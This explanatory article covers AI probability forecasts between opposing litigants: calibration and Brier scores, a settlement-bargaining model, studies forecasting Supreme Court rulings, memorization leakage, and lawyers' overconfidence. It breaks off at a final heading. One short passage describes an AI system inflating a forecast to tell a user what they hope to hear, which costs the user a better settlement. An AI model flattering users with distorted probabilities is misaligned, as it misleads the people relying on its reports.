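# AI forecasts between opposing parties: calibration, strategic use and honest reporting

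## Probability forecasts and bargaining between opponents

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Weather services issue them for rain, and nearly everyone who reads one wants it to be accurate. But opponents in a dispute want opposite outcomes, each acts on what it believes about its chances, and either may want the other side to see a particular number. Lawyers have long given their clients such estimates, and AI systems now provide them too. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, describes firms such as Blue J Legal of Toronto, which trained its software on tax law and precedents so that accountants, lawyers and even judges can assess how a court would probably rule.

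Suppose a supplier (the plaintiff) sues a restaurant chain (the defendant) for $100,000 over a cancelled order. Before the trial, both sides ask an AI system for the plaintiff's chance of winning, and each types in its own account of the contract and the emails. The system tells the supplier 70% and the chain 50%. Each side now has to decide how far to trust its forecast and what to offer or accept based on it.

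### What makes a probability good

The verdict in this one case cannot show whether 70% was right, since the supplier either wins or loses. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) make the same point about a presidential election in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*. The election happens once, so nobody can count how often each outcome occurs. But people can check a forecaster's record over many cases. A forecaster, human or machine, is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities it states.

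A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. Suppose ten lawsuits go to judgment and the plaintiffs win five. One forecaster gave every plaintiff a 50% chance of winning. It is perfectly calibrated because half of them won, but its forecasts are useless to anyone who already knew that plaintiffs win about half the time. Another forecaster gave 80% to five of the cases, of which the plaintiffs won four, and 20% to the other five, of which they won one. It is also perfectly calibrated, but unlike the first forecaster it has *resolution*, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

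The *Brier score* picks up the difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. The flat forecaster is off by 0.5 every time, so it scores 0.5 squared, or 0.25. For the sorting forecaster, each of the four wins at 80% adds 0.04 and the one loss adds 0.64, which makes 0.80. The five cases at 20%, with one win and four losses, add another 0.80. The total is 1.60 over ten cases, so the score is 0.16.

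A third forecaster sorts the cases into the same two piles but is overconfident, giving 95% to one pile and 5% to the other. The usual measure of this fault is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each group of similar forecasts, where larger groups count for more. Here the gap is 15 percentage points in both piles.

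| Forecaster | Forecasts for the ten cases | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50% for all | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sorting | 80% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% for five, 5% for five | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The overconfident forecaster has a much better Brier score than the flat one, even though its 95% really means 80%. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) warn in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that a good Brier score does not show whether the probabilities can be taken at face value. An old decomposition, which Li, Li and Cong (2026) apply to language models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, shows why. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution (how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones), plus a term for how evenly the outcomes divide. For the overconfident forecaster that is 0.0225 − 0.09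 + 0.25, or 0.1825, and the credit for resolution is much larger than the penalty for miscalibration.

Neither measure will do alone. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, a system can push its ECE towards zero just by repeating the overall average, which is the flat forecaster's trick, and the figure also shifts with the way the analyst draws the groups. The Brier score resists that sort of gaming because it is a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it truly believes. The algebra is short. If the forecaster believes q and reports r, its expected penalty is

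q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the only part it controls, (r − q)², is smallest when r equals q. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21, and a report of 0.9 raises it to 0.25. Plenty of reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Charge the forecaster the plain distance between report and outcome, without squaring, and the honest report of 0.7 costs 0.42 on average while a report of 1 costs only 0.30, so the rule pays it to exaggerate. All this assumes that the report leaves the event alone, which a published forecast of a bank run, for instance, may not do.

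Collina and colleagues show how calibration benefits a user who relies on forecasts. Suppose the user's payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the expected calibration error (ECE) is at most ε. A user who treats each forecast as the true probability then does at least as well, to within 2ε, as under any other policy that uses only the forecasts. The guarantee does not cover users who have other information, and litigants always do. The supplier, for example, has read its own emails. If it left a damaging one out of the description it typed in, a 70% forecast that is accurate across all the cases that look like this one may be far too high for this one, and only the supplier is in a position to know that.

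### From two probabilities to a settlement

The two sides can avoid the trial by agreeing on a payment, and economists have a simple model of when they will. In Gans's version, the court awards J if the plaintiff wins, and a trial costs the plaintiff cP and the defendant cD. The plaintiff estimates the probability of a plaintiff win as pP, and the defendant estimates it as pD. In the example here, J is 100 and cP and cD are 15 each, in thousands of dollars.

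The plaintiff expects a trial to bring in pP·J − cP, and will take no less than that to drop the case. The defendant expects a trial to cost pD·J + cD, and will pay no more than that to be rid of it. Any payment between these two figures suits both sides better than going to court. The payments in that interval make up the *settlement range*, and the range exists only if

(pP − pD)J ≤ cP + cD

In words, the parties settle unless their disagreement, measured in money, is larger than the legal costs they would save. If they have equal bargaining power they split the gain down the middle, and the payment is

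½(pP + pD)J + ½(cD − cP)

In the lawsuit, the supplier will take no less than 70 − 15 = 55 at a probability of 0.7, and the chain will pay up to 50 + 15 = 65 at 0.5. They settle halfway, at 60. If only the supplier's AI forecast changes, to 90%, the supplier wants at least 75 while the chain still stops at 65, so the case goes to trial and costs them 30 in total. With these stakes, the parties can still settle if their beliefs differ by up to 30 percentage points. If the claim were for 300 and the trial cost the same, the limit would be 10 points.

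When both sides adopt the same forecast, they no longer disagree about the odds, so they settle and save the 30 in costs even if the forecast is badly wrong. The forecast's quality affects how much the defendant pays the plaintiff. In the ten lawsuits discussed earlier, 100 is at stake in each case and both sides have equal costs. If every pair of litigants bargains from a shared forecast, all ten cases settle at 50 under the flat forecaster. Under the sorting forecaster five settle at 80 and five at 20, and under the overconfident one five settle at 95 and five at 5. The total is 500 each time, which is also what the courts would have awarded, but the individual settlements can still be far off. Under the flat forecaster, each plaintiff with a strong case gets 30 too little and each plaintiff with a weak one gets 30 too much. Under the overconfident forecaster, each defendant facing a strong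 case pays 15 too much.

The model makes simplifying assumptions that matter for what comes later. Gans takes both parties to be risk-neutral, meaning they value a certain 50 the same as an even chance of 100. A small firm that would go under if it lost may accept much less than 50. The judgment is all or nothing. Each side knows the other's costs and beliefs, yet neither changes its mind on learning that the other disagrees. In practice, a chain that sees the supplier turn down 60 may start to wonder what evidence the supplier has. The parties also never miss a deal that lies within the range, whereas real negotiators sometimes lose one by bluffing. The model leaves out lawyers' interest in their own fees, as well as precedent and reputation, which can make a company fight a small claim to discourage the next one.

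The formulas above assume the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs. Under the English rule the loser pays both sides' costs, and the same reasoning gives a different condition for settlement: (pP − pD)(J + cP + cD) ≤ cP + cD. In the supplier's case, the largest gap that still allows a settlement shrinks from 30 points to about 23. Beliefs of 0.75 and 0.5 would lead to a settlement under the American rule but a trial under the English rule, because each optimist now expects the other side to pay the costs.

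### How well AI systems forecast

At the end of 2025, how well AI models forecast depended heavily on the set-up. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built KalshiBench from 300 yes-or-no questions on Kalshi, a US prediction market (an exchange where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price works as a probability). Five leading models answered from the text of the question alone. Their expected calibration error ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2, and only Claude did better than someone who answered 40%, the overall share of yes outcomes, every time. GPT-5.2's figure needs some care because the model gave just one forecast below 50%, which suggests that it often reported confidence in its own answer, yes or no, when the prompt asked for the chance of yes. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*,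 tested a system developed at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several AI agents search the news independently, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a statistical correction adjusts the result. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records at this kind of prediction. On 1,610 harder questions from a busy prediction market, it scored 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price. Unlike Nel, who found overconfidence, Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged, answering perhaps 60% where 85% was right, so the correction moved forecasts further from 50%.

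By December 2026 the best systems forecast general questions about as well as the best people. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically level with superforecasters, and Cassi's ranked ahead of them on questions drawn from prediction markets. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, a caveat the institute also lists. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest in which people and bots forecast at the same time. Ten professionals at the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, well within the range of chance; in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20. Four of the ten professionals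 still finished above every individual bot. Market prices are harder to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, went through the ForecastBench record up to August and found no forecaster, human or machine, that demonstrably beat the price the benchmark had shown it. When Wang and colleagues blocked the market sites and let AI agents do their own research, the leading agents, built on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, matched Polymarket's prices on 54 questions. Across all 287 questions, though, the best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always forecasting 50%. Most of these top results came from specialised systems, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ordinary chatbots about six months behind them.

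### Three ways a forecast goes wrong between opponents

A forecast can fail to help the supplier and the chain because it is inaccurate, because someone distorts or hides it, or because it changes the event it predicts.

The benchmarks measure inaccuracy mostly on questions about public affairs, where there is news to find. Much of the models' skill seems to come from research. Search tools improved the score of all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with them, while the four Claude models that Li and colleagues tested without search beat the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033 on the Brier score. There is little online about a dispute over a cancelled restaurant order. It helps if the parties supply documents, but then the forecast depends on what they choose to supply. Researchers have had to measure AI systems' calibration on court decisions separately. If the forecast helps the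 parties settle, there will be no verdict to check it against.

Money gives the parties a reason to distort or hide forecasts. In the settlement formula, every 10 points that the supplier can add to the chain's estimate of the supplier's chances raise the payment by $5,000. The supplier could therefore gain by showing the chain a forecast of 80% and withholding one of 40%, or by rewording the question until the system gives a favourable answer. The system may also distort forecasts unprompted, if it tends to give users the answers they hope for. This can hurt the user. Suppose the honest figure is 70% and the system gives the supplier 90%. The supplier then turns down a settlement of $60,000 and goes to a trial worth $55,000 to it. Benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting any of this, because the people who put questions to ForecastBench aren't in lawsuits over the answers.

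The last kind of failure can occur even when the forecaster is honest and well informed. Suppose the chain reads that the supplier has a 90% chance of winning, becomes alarmed, and replaces its lawyer with a specialist who finds a witness nobody had thought to call. The supplier's chance drops to 60%. The 90% forecast was correct when the system gave it, but it was wrong by the time the trial began because the chain had read it. A forecast of 60% might also have been wrong, because the chain might then have kept its old lawyer and left the supplier's chance at 90%.

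## Forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions

Researchers who want to test forecasts of court rulings usually turn to the US Supreme Court, which reviews the decisions of lower courts. The side that lost below (the petitioner) asks the Court to *reverse* the decision, and the other side (the respondent) asks it to *affirm*. Both sides file written briefs, and their lawyers then answer questions from the nine justices at a public hearing called the oral argument. Weeks or months later, the Court publishes its ruling and each justice's vote. A forecaster can therefore read nearly everything the justices read, and anyone can check the forecast afterwards. The same nine people also decide almost every case, and forecasters can study their long record of votes, opinions and questions. Forecasters often have much less information about lower-court judges (National Law Review, *Can Legal AI Platforms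 Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?*, 2026).

The drawbacks are the small number of cases and the way the Court picks them. The Court heard only 59 in the term that began in October 2025 (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in review*). The justices seldom take a case just to agree with the lower court, so petitioners have an advantage. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts their historical success rate at 66% or more. Someone who knows no law can therefore get about two-thirds of the cases right by always forecasting a reversal, and an accuracy figure means little without that comparison.

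### Early algorithms and FantasySCOTUS

In the best-known early contest between a machine and people, Theodore Ruger and three colleagues tested a statistical model against legal experts on the 2002 term. The model used six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party was appealing and whether the lower court's decision leaned liberal or conservative. The experts, 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, forecast cases in their own fields before the oral argument. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) reports that the model and the experts did about equally well on individual votes, at 67 or 68%, but the model got 75% of the cases right and the experts only 59%. Taking a majority vote among the experts on each case raised their figure to 66%. Similar accuracy on votes can lead to different accuracy on cases because one or two justices decide a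 close case, so a mistake about their votes matters more than a mistake about a vote that doesn't change the outcome.

In 2017 Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a model that forecast decisions from 1816 to 2015, using earlier terms to forecast each term. It got about 72% of the votes and 70% of the cases right. In 2009 Blackman had launched FantasySCOTUS, an online league whose players forecast how the justices will vote. He recalls on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the best players got up to 85% of cases right, while an algorithm he built with colleagues reached about 70% at its peak. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) tested more than 275,000 ways of combining the players' forecasts and reports a peak accuracy of over 80%, though the best result from so many candidates probably owes something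 to luck. Still, in the 2024 term the league's players got 76% of the cases and 81% of the votes right, and their accuracy on votes was well above that of the algorithms of the time.

None of the earlier forecasting studies that Stiglitz reviewed reported calibration. They counted how often the forecaster picked the winner.

### A language model trained on the justices' votes

Stiglitz, who teaches at Cornell University, took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify, and *fine-tuned* it (continued its training on a narrower task) on the 2010 to 2023 terms. He then tested it on the 2024 term. Holding back a whole term matters because cases in the same term share influences, such as the public mood and relations among the justices. An earlier model by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues predicted 74% of cases correctly, but cases from the same terms were shuffled between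 its training and test sets, so it could learn some of those influences before it was tested.

For each case, other AI models first condensed the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript into a structured summary. It covered the legal issues, which side each justice questioned, how the questions leaned and who interrupted whom. The fine-tuned model then used the summary to estimate the probability that a particular justice would vote to reverse. Stiglitz left out press commentary and the date of the ruling, since a long wait can suggest that the justices are divided.

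Forecasts of individual votes can be well calibrated even when forecasts of case outcomes are not, because the outcome also depends on how often the justices vote together. Suppose each justice has a 70% chance of voting to reverse. The chance that at least five do so is 90% if they all decide independently, but only 70% if all nine always vote together. The forecasts of individual votes could be perfectly calibrated in both situations.

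Stiglitz handles this by simulating each case 10,000 times. Each run draws one random influence that all the justices share and a separate one for each justice, which together determine each vote. He arranges the draws so that each justice still votes to reverse as often as the model forecast. The forecast for the case is the share of runs in which the Court reverses. Stiglitz fitted the strength of the shared influence to validation data.

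The table shows how the model did on the 2024 term. Stiglitz also updated the two older methods and ran them on the same term.

| Forecaster | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' method | 68% | 75% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method | 68% | 72% |
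| Always forecasting reversal | 65% | 73% |

The Katz method's 75% drops to 73% if it uses only what was known at the time of the argument. So neither of the older methods forecast case outcomes noticeably better that term than predicting a reversal every time.

Much of the new model's skill comes from the oral argument transcripts. Without them it got 40 of the 56 cases right, one fewer than it would have by always forecasting reversal. The transcripts added ten points or more to its accuracy on Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and almost nothing on Justices Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Chief Justice Roberts had earlier used a much simpler method, counting the questions each side got at oral argument. In his sample of 28 cases, the side that got more questions lost 86% of the time.

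This limits how useful the forecast is in a negotiation. By oral argument, both sides have already paid for their briefs and preparation, so settling would save them little. A litigant who wants to settle earlier has to rely on the weaker forecast.

The model did best where the justices split along familiar lines. It was right in about 90% of the cases decided in June, against 67% of those from March to May, even though the Court tends to leave its most controversial rulings until the end of the term. It was also right in eight of the nine 6–3 decisions. It did poorly when the Court unanimously affirmed the lower court, expecting a reversal in five of those six cases. According to Stiglitz, when a case gives only a weak signal, the model relies on the fact that the Court usually reverses.

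### How much 56 cases can show

The standard error of an accuracy of 82% over 56 cases is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 56) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range from roughly 72% to 92%, which takes in both the crowd's 76% and the 73% from always forecasting reversal. The lead over the crowd comes down to a handful of rulings. Stiglitz breaks down 54 of the cases by the size of the majority, and in that breakdown the model got 44 right and the crowd 42.

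Even the model's lead over the simplest rule, always forecasting reversal, is less secure than it looks, because it depends entirely on nine cases. In those nine, the model forecast an affirmance, and it was right in seven. In the other 47, it forecast reversal, as the rule did. Coin flips would get at least seven of nine right about one time in eleven.

The comparison with the crowd is also a little unfair to the model, because players could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before the ruling, while the model's forecasts were final right after the argument. Across some 500 individual votes, though, the crowd was seven points ahead. That lead is harder to attribute to chance, even though a forecaster who misreads a case tends to get several of its votes wrong at once.

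The model had a Brier score of 0.17 on votes. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for always forecasting reversal, but that benchmark is very easy to beat. It gives reversal a probability of 100% every time, and so incurs the maximum penalty on the 35% of votes that went the other way. A constant forecast of 65%, the overall reversal rate, would score 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23, and the model's squared error is around a quarter lower than that. On cases, the model scored 0.16, while a constant forecast of 73%, the share the Court reversed, would have scored 0.20. The forecasts therefore contain real information, but the improvement is much smaller than the halving that Stiglitz's comparison suggests. He also describes the score as close to those of human superforecasters, which is hard to interpret because Brier scores depend on how difficult the questions are.

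The expected calibration error was 0.058 on votes, using ten groups, and 0.09 on cases, using three because there were so few cases. Both figures look respectable, and chance could account for much of them. In small groups, observed frequencies differ by chance from even perfectly calibrated forecasts, and with 56 cases in three groups this alone would produce an error of roughly 0.07. The data are therefore compatible with anything from very good to fairly mediocre calibration on cases.

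The model shows some signs of being too cautious. Its average forecast of reversal was about 65%, while the Court reversed in 73% of the cases. It was also right every time it was at least 75% confident of an outcome. A calibrated forecaster should be wrong on one in five of its 80% forecasts, so this perfect record may be a sign of underconfidence, although Stiglitz presents it as evidence that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. If the pattern lasted, both sides in a case would do well to treat the model's 80% as a higher probability. Alur and colleagues found the same kind of hedging in their forecasting system before they corrected for it.

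### What general-purpose chatbots get right

Litigants are more likely to ask a chatbot for a forecast than to fine-tune a model of their own. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every case argued in the 2025 term. Some of the forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment and had little to do with the law in the particular case. The models also forecast too many ideologically divided rulings, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, often technical grounds.

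Knowledge of the justices' ideological alignment can pass for legal skill. Six of the justices are conservatives and three are liberals. A model that always forecast a 6–3 split along those lines, and always guessed correctly which way the conservatives would go, would get all nine votes right when the Court split that way and six when it ruled unanimously. In a term split equally between these two outcomes, it would get 83% of the votes right, slightly more than FantasySCOTUS players did in 2024, even though it could not tell which cases would divide the Court. Lawyers on both sides already know which justices tend to vote together, so they would value the part of the forecast that depends on their own case.

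*Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, a Next Big Idea Club article by a writer with a book on the Court, also describes an AI model that predicted too many divided rulings. Given the briefs from the 2024 term, the popular model forecast unanimity in 21% of the cases and a 6–3 vote in 42%, but 42% were unanimous. Stiglitz's figures for that term agree, with 23 unanimous rulings out of 54 and nine decided 6–3.

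Newer models have since surpassed the ones that produced these results, and may forecast better. General models have also not always done badly at picking winners. Amit Haim and colleagues, whose work Stiglitz mentions, prompted several general models and correctly predicted between 76% and 82% of the 2023 term's cases, slightly below the human crowd that year.

The Economist has run a more public trial with SCOTUSbot, which asks language models about the Court's headline cases. According to its article *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump*, the bot predicted that the president would lose 8–1 over his attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. He did lose, but the case was a weak test because, as Feldman notes, the Washington Post had rated his chances as extremely low even before the argument. Members of the public could compete against the bot on the 2025 term's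 big cases in Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, which closed on 1 July 2026. Neither organisation appears to have published a final tally.

### Models that have already read the decision

A language model learns from a vast collection of text, and for any ruling older than its training data, that text may include the ruling itself. Asked to "forecast" such a case, the model can simply remember who won. Suppose it remembers the outcome in a share m of the test cases and gets a share a of the others right. Its measured accuracy is then

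m + (1 − m)a

If a model has memorized the outcomes of 40% of the past Supreme Court cases it is tested on and predicts 70% of the rest correctly, it scores 82%. Its accuracy on pending cases would be only 70%. Its probabilities on the past cases would look good too, because its forecasts would be confident in exactly the cases whose outcomes it had memorized. A party to a new dispute who relied on that record would trust the model too much.

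Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks a lot like this in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* They gave ten recent models the facts and the central yes-or-no question of 110 divided Supreme Court cases decided by June 2025. In one condition, the models got no briefs, transcript or information about any justice, yet their answers matched the majority's 91% of the time on average, and 97% of the time for Claude Opus 5. Stiglitz's model had far more information but was right 82% of the time, on a term where many of the rulings were unanimous.

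Memorization seems the most likely explanation, although the summaries of the facts came from a website that also covers the outcomes, and their wording may have hinted at the result. The rest of the experiment is consistent with memorization. When Zheng and colleagues described the legal philosophy of a justice who had dissented and asked how that justice would answer, the models answered correctly only 41% of the time. Their answers seem to have leaned toward the side that won.

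Models told to ignore what happened after a certain date sometimes still use it. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' written reasoning into single claims, checked when each claim could first have been known, and weighted it by how much it moved the forecast. On questions whose answers could have been in the training data, between 1% and 5% of the weighted reasoning relied on later knowledge, despite the cut-off date in the prompt. The method can only detect what a model writes down, so it might miss a model that remembers the winner and then builds a plausible legal argument for that outcome. Zhang and colleagues regard legal outcomes as less prone to the problem than share prices or basketball salaries, because rulings depend mostly on precedent and procedure that are already on record. That may be true of an obscure contract case, but Supreme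 Court rulings attract much commentary, and the 91% suggests that models remember them well.

Web search can also leak information from after the cut-off. When Zhang and colleagues let models search with a date filter, on questions too recent for them to have memorised, 17% to 19% of the weighted reasoning still drew on later information. Date filters can fail because web pages carry wrong dates or people edit them later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a subtler example, in which a date-limited search returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article did not reveal the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, but it was relevant to the query only because of that attack.

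It is also hard to know exactly which documents a model was trained on. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that one open model's texts from the US central bank's rate-setting committee stopped in November 2022, a year before the cut-off date given by the model's developers. A stated cut-off is therefore only a rough guide for any one kind of document, including court opinions.

Stiglitz's test is less exposed to leaked outcomes than most, since Meta released Llama 3.1 before the 2024 term began. However, newer AI models prepared the case summaries, and any model trained on a case's outcome might have described the stakes in a way that favoured the winner. The run without oral argument is some evidence against such a leak in the summaries of the briefs, because it used the same kind of summaries and still did worse than always forecasting reversal. Outcomes could still have leaked through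 the way the models described the justices' questions.

The surest remedy is to publish the forecast before the ruling. National Law Review did this on 17 June 2026 with *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a warrant that made Google hand over the location data of phones near a bank robbery. Three legal AI products (CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé) received the same briefs and transcript. All three forecast a reversal in Chatrie's favour, two by 5–4 and the other by 7–2. Feldman recounts that, after the argument, the Associated Press thought the Court was leaning the other way. The justices then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, as Chatrie had argued. The products predicted the direction better than the reporters did, but Chatrie was the petitioner, so anyone who always backs the petitioner would also have picked his side.

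Stiglitz is running a longer test of this kind by posting his model's forecasts for the 2025 term online while the cases are pending. At 56 cases a term, a forecaster that stays 82% accurate would need about three terms to score two standard errors above a crowd that is 76% accurate.

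## Forecasts of ordinary lawsuits while they are pending

A Supreme Court case nearly always ends in a ruling, so a forecaster eventually learns who won. Ordinary lawsuits like the supplier's often settle, and both sides need a forecast long before a judge would rule. They have usually relied on their lawyers for one, so the first question is whether an AI forecast improves on a lawyer's.

### How well lawyers predict their own cases

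Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked lawyers in 44 US states to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. The lawyers named the minimum result they would consider a win and estimated their chance of getting that or better. The researchers phoned again once the cases were over and could check 481 forecasts. On average the lawyers had given themselves a 64% chance, and 57% of them achieved at least their minimum.

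That seven-point gap combines larger errors that partly cancel out. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or lower gave an average of 27%, yet 48% of them succeeded. Those who said between 46% and 65% were about right. Civil lawyers who said more than 75% gave an average of 81%, but only 63% of them succeeded. Large differences in confidence went with only small differences in results, so the forecasts had little resolution. Errors of this size can prevent a settlement. If the supplier's lawyer says 81% when 63% is right, the least the supplier will accept rises from $48,000 to $66,000, just above the $65,000 the chain would pay.

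In civil cases, the overconfidence was mostly on the plaintiffs' side. Lawyers on both sides put their chance of reaching their goal at 65% on average, but 52% of the plaintiffs' lawyers reached it, against 63% of the defendants'. Experience made no difference, and neither did having lawyers list reasons why they might fail before they gave a number, although that exercise has reduced overconfidence on general-knowledge questions. Part of the reason may be that lawyers do not notice when they fall short. Asked afterwards, 66% said that they had reached their goal, and two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the result.

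The study has two weaknesses. Of the 859 lawyers who made a forecast, 44% are missing from the results, mostly because their trial had slipped past the end of the study, so slow cases are underrepresented. The lawyers also chose their own goals, so a forecast could fail because the goal was ambitious rather than because the lawyer misread the law. Clients may be no better at forecasting, since litigants in Mexico City's labour court were also overconfident.

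Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, measured the cost of refusing to settle in 2,054 California cases from 2002 to 2005 that went to trial or arbitration after the two sides had exchanged offers. They counted a "decision error" whenever a party did no better than the last offer it had refused. Plaintiffs made such an error in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made one in 24% of cases, at an average cost of $1.14 million.

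The figures don't show that most of these plaintiffs misjudged their chances, because a plaintiff can be right to refuse an offer even when it will probably lose. Suppose the supplier has a 40% chance of winning $100,000 and the chain offers $20,000. A trial is worth an average of $25,000 to the supplier after legal costs, so it should refuse, even though 60% of the time it will lose and seem to have made an error. Many of the refusals in California may have been of this kind. The averages that Kiser and colleagues give for each group of cases imply an overall average award of about $536,000, compared with an average final offer of $112,000 and an average final demand of $667,000. Before legal costs, plaintiffs and defendants therefore each gained as a group by refusing the other side's terms, though very large awards probably account for much of this.

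The sample also makes lawyers look worse than they are. Cases tend to reach trial when either side is too hopeful, because that stops them from settling. Even if lawyers were right on average across all their cases, they would look overconfident in the ones that went to trial.

### A forecast at every filing

Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, built a model that forecasts the outcome of a lawsuit from the court record while the case is still open. They took a random sample of 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 US states. The cases contain 835,190 filings and court orders. After each one, the model gives the probabilities that the plaintiff will win, lose (which includes dismissal) or settle.

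A language model first answers a fixed list of questions about the document, such as what kind of claim it concerns and which motions are pending, and writes a short summary. Other software converts the text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then finds the 10, 50 or 1,000 earlier cases most similar to this one and calculates how often the plaintiff won. Those win rates go into a statistical model along with facts about the parties, the judge and the law firms, 98 inputs in all. The five most influential inputs were all win rates in similar earlier cases, and the identities of the judge and the law firms added little beyond those rates.

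Lera and colleagues took three precautions against using information that a litigant could not have had at the time:

- They removed the document that recorded the outcome, and everything filed on or after its date.
- They calculated the win rates only from cases that had ended before the current case began.
- They trained the model on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

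The language model's training data could still have included text about a few of the cases, but ordinary lawsuits attract far less commentary than Supreme Court rulings do.

The most probable of the three outcomes was correct for 61% of the test documents. Always forecasting a settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been correct for 45%. The model was much more accurate when it was confident. When it gave a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave a plaintiff loss a probability that high, it was right 95% of the time. But it made such confident forecasts for only about one document in twenty, and in the middle of the range it was right about half the time. Lera and colleagues report no Brier score or expected calibration error, so it is hard to say how good the probabilities are overall.

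The model also forecasts settlement too often. It correctly identified 84% of the documents from settled cases, but only 57% of its settlement forecasts were right, which implies that it forecast settlement for about two-thirds of all documents. Such forecasts may help an insurer plan its budget, but the supplier and the chain already know that they might settle and need to know what would happen if they didn't.

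### Why more information helped only in the easier cases

To measure how uncertain a forecast is, Lera and colleagues use its *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the three outcomes. If the model gives one outcome 100%, the entropy is 0. If it splits the probability evenly between two outcomes, the entropy is 0.69, and if it gives each of the three a third, the entropy reaches its maximum of about 1.10. Lera and colleagues call a case complex when its entropy is high.

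They then compared the full model with a basic one that had no information about similar cases, the text of the filings, the judge or the law firms. The basic model was right for 58% of documents, only three percentage points fewer than the full model. The two models seldom disagreed on the least complex documents, but when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the basic one 2%. They disagreed on 45% of the most complex documents and were right about equally often.

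Lera and colleagues conclude that richer information sharpens forecasts in cases that are already fairly clear and does little for the hard ones. The law may not settle some disputes, or the decisive evidence may never appear in the court record, and their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their method also makes this result more likely, because they sorted the documents by the full model's own certainty. A case therefore counts as easy when the extra information points strongly to one outcome, and as hard when it leaves the full model's first choice barely more probable than its second.

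Although the record grows as a case goes on, the forecasts become less certain on average, with entropy rising from 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest. The average rises because the clear cases end early and leave the uncertain ones behind. Among cases of the same length, entropy stays almost flat, between 0.82 and 0.84. A forecaster that keeps learning relevant facts should become more certain on average, so the later filings evidently contained little that this model could use. The parties may still learn a lot from witnesses and from documents that nobody files with the court.

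In an ordinary lawsuit, a forecast from the public record seems to be about as informative at the start as later on, so the supplier and the chain would gain little by paying for another year of motions before consulting one. This is more promising for settlement talks than the Supreme Court results, where useful forecasts came only after oral argument, too late to save either side much money.

### The cases that courts never decide

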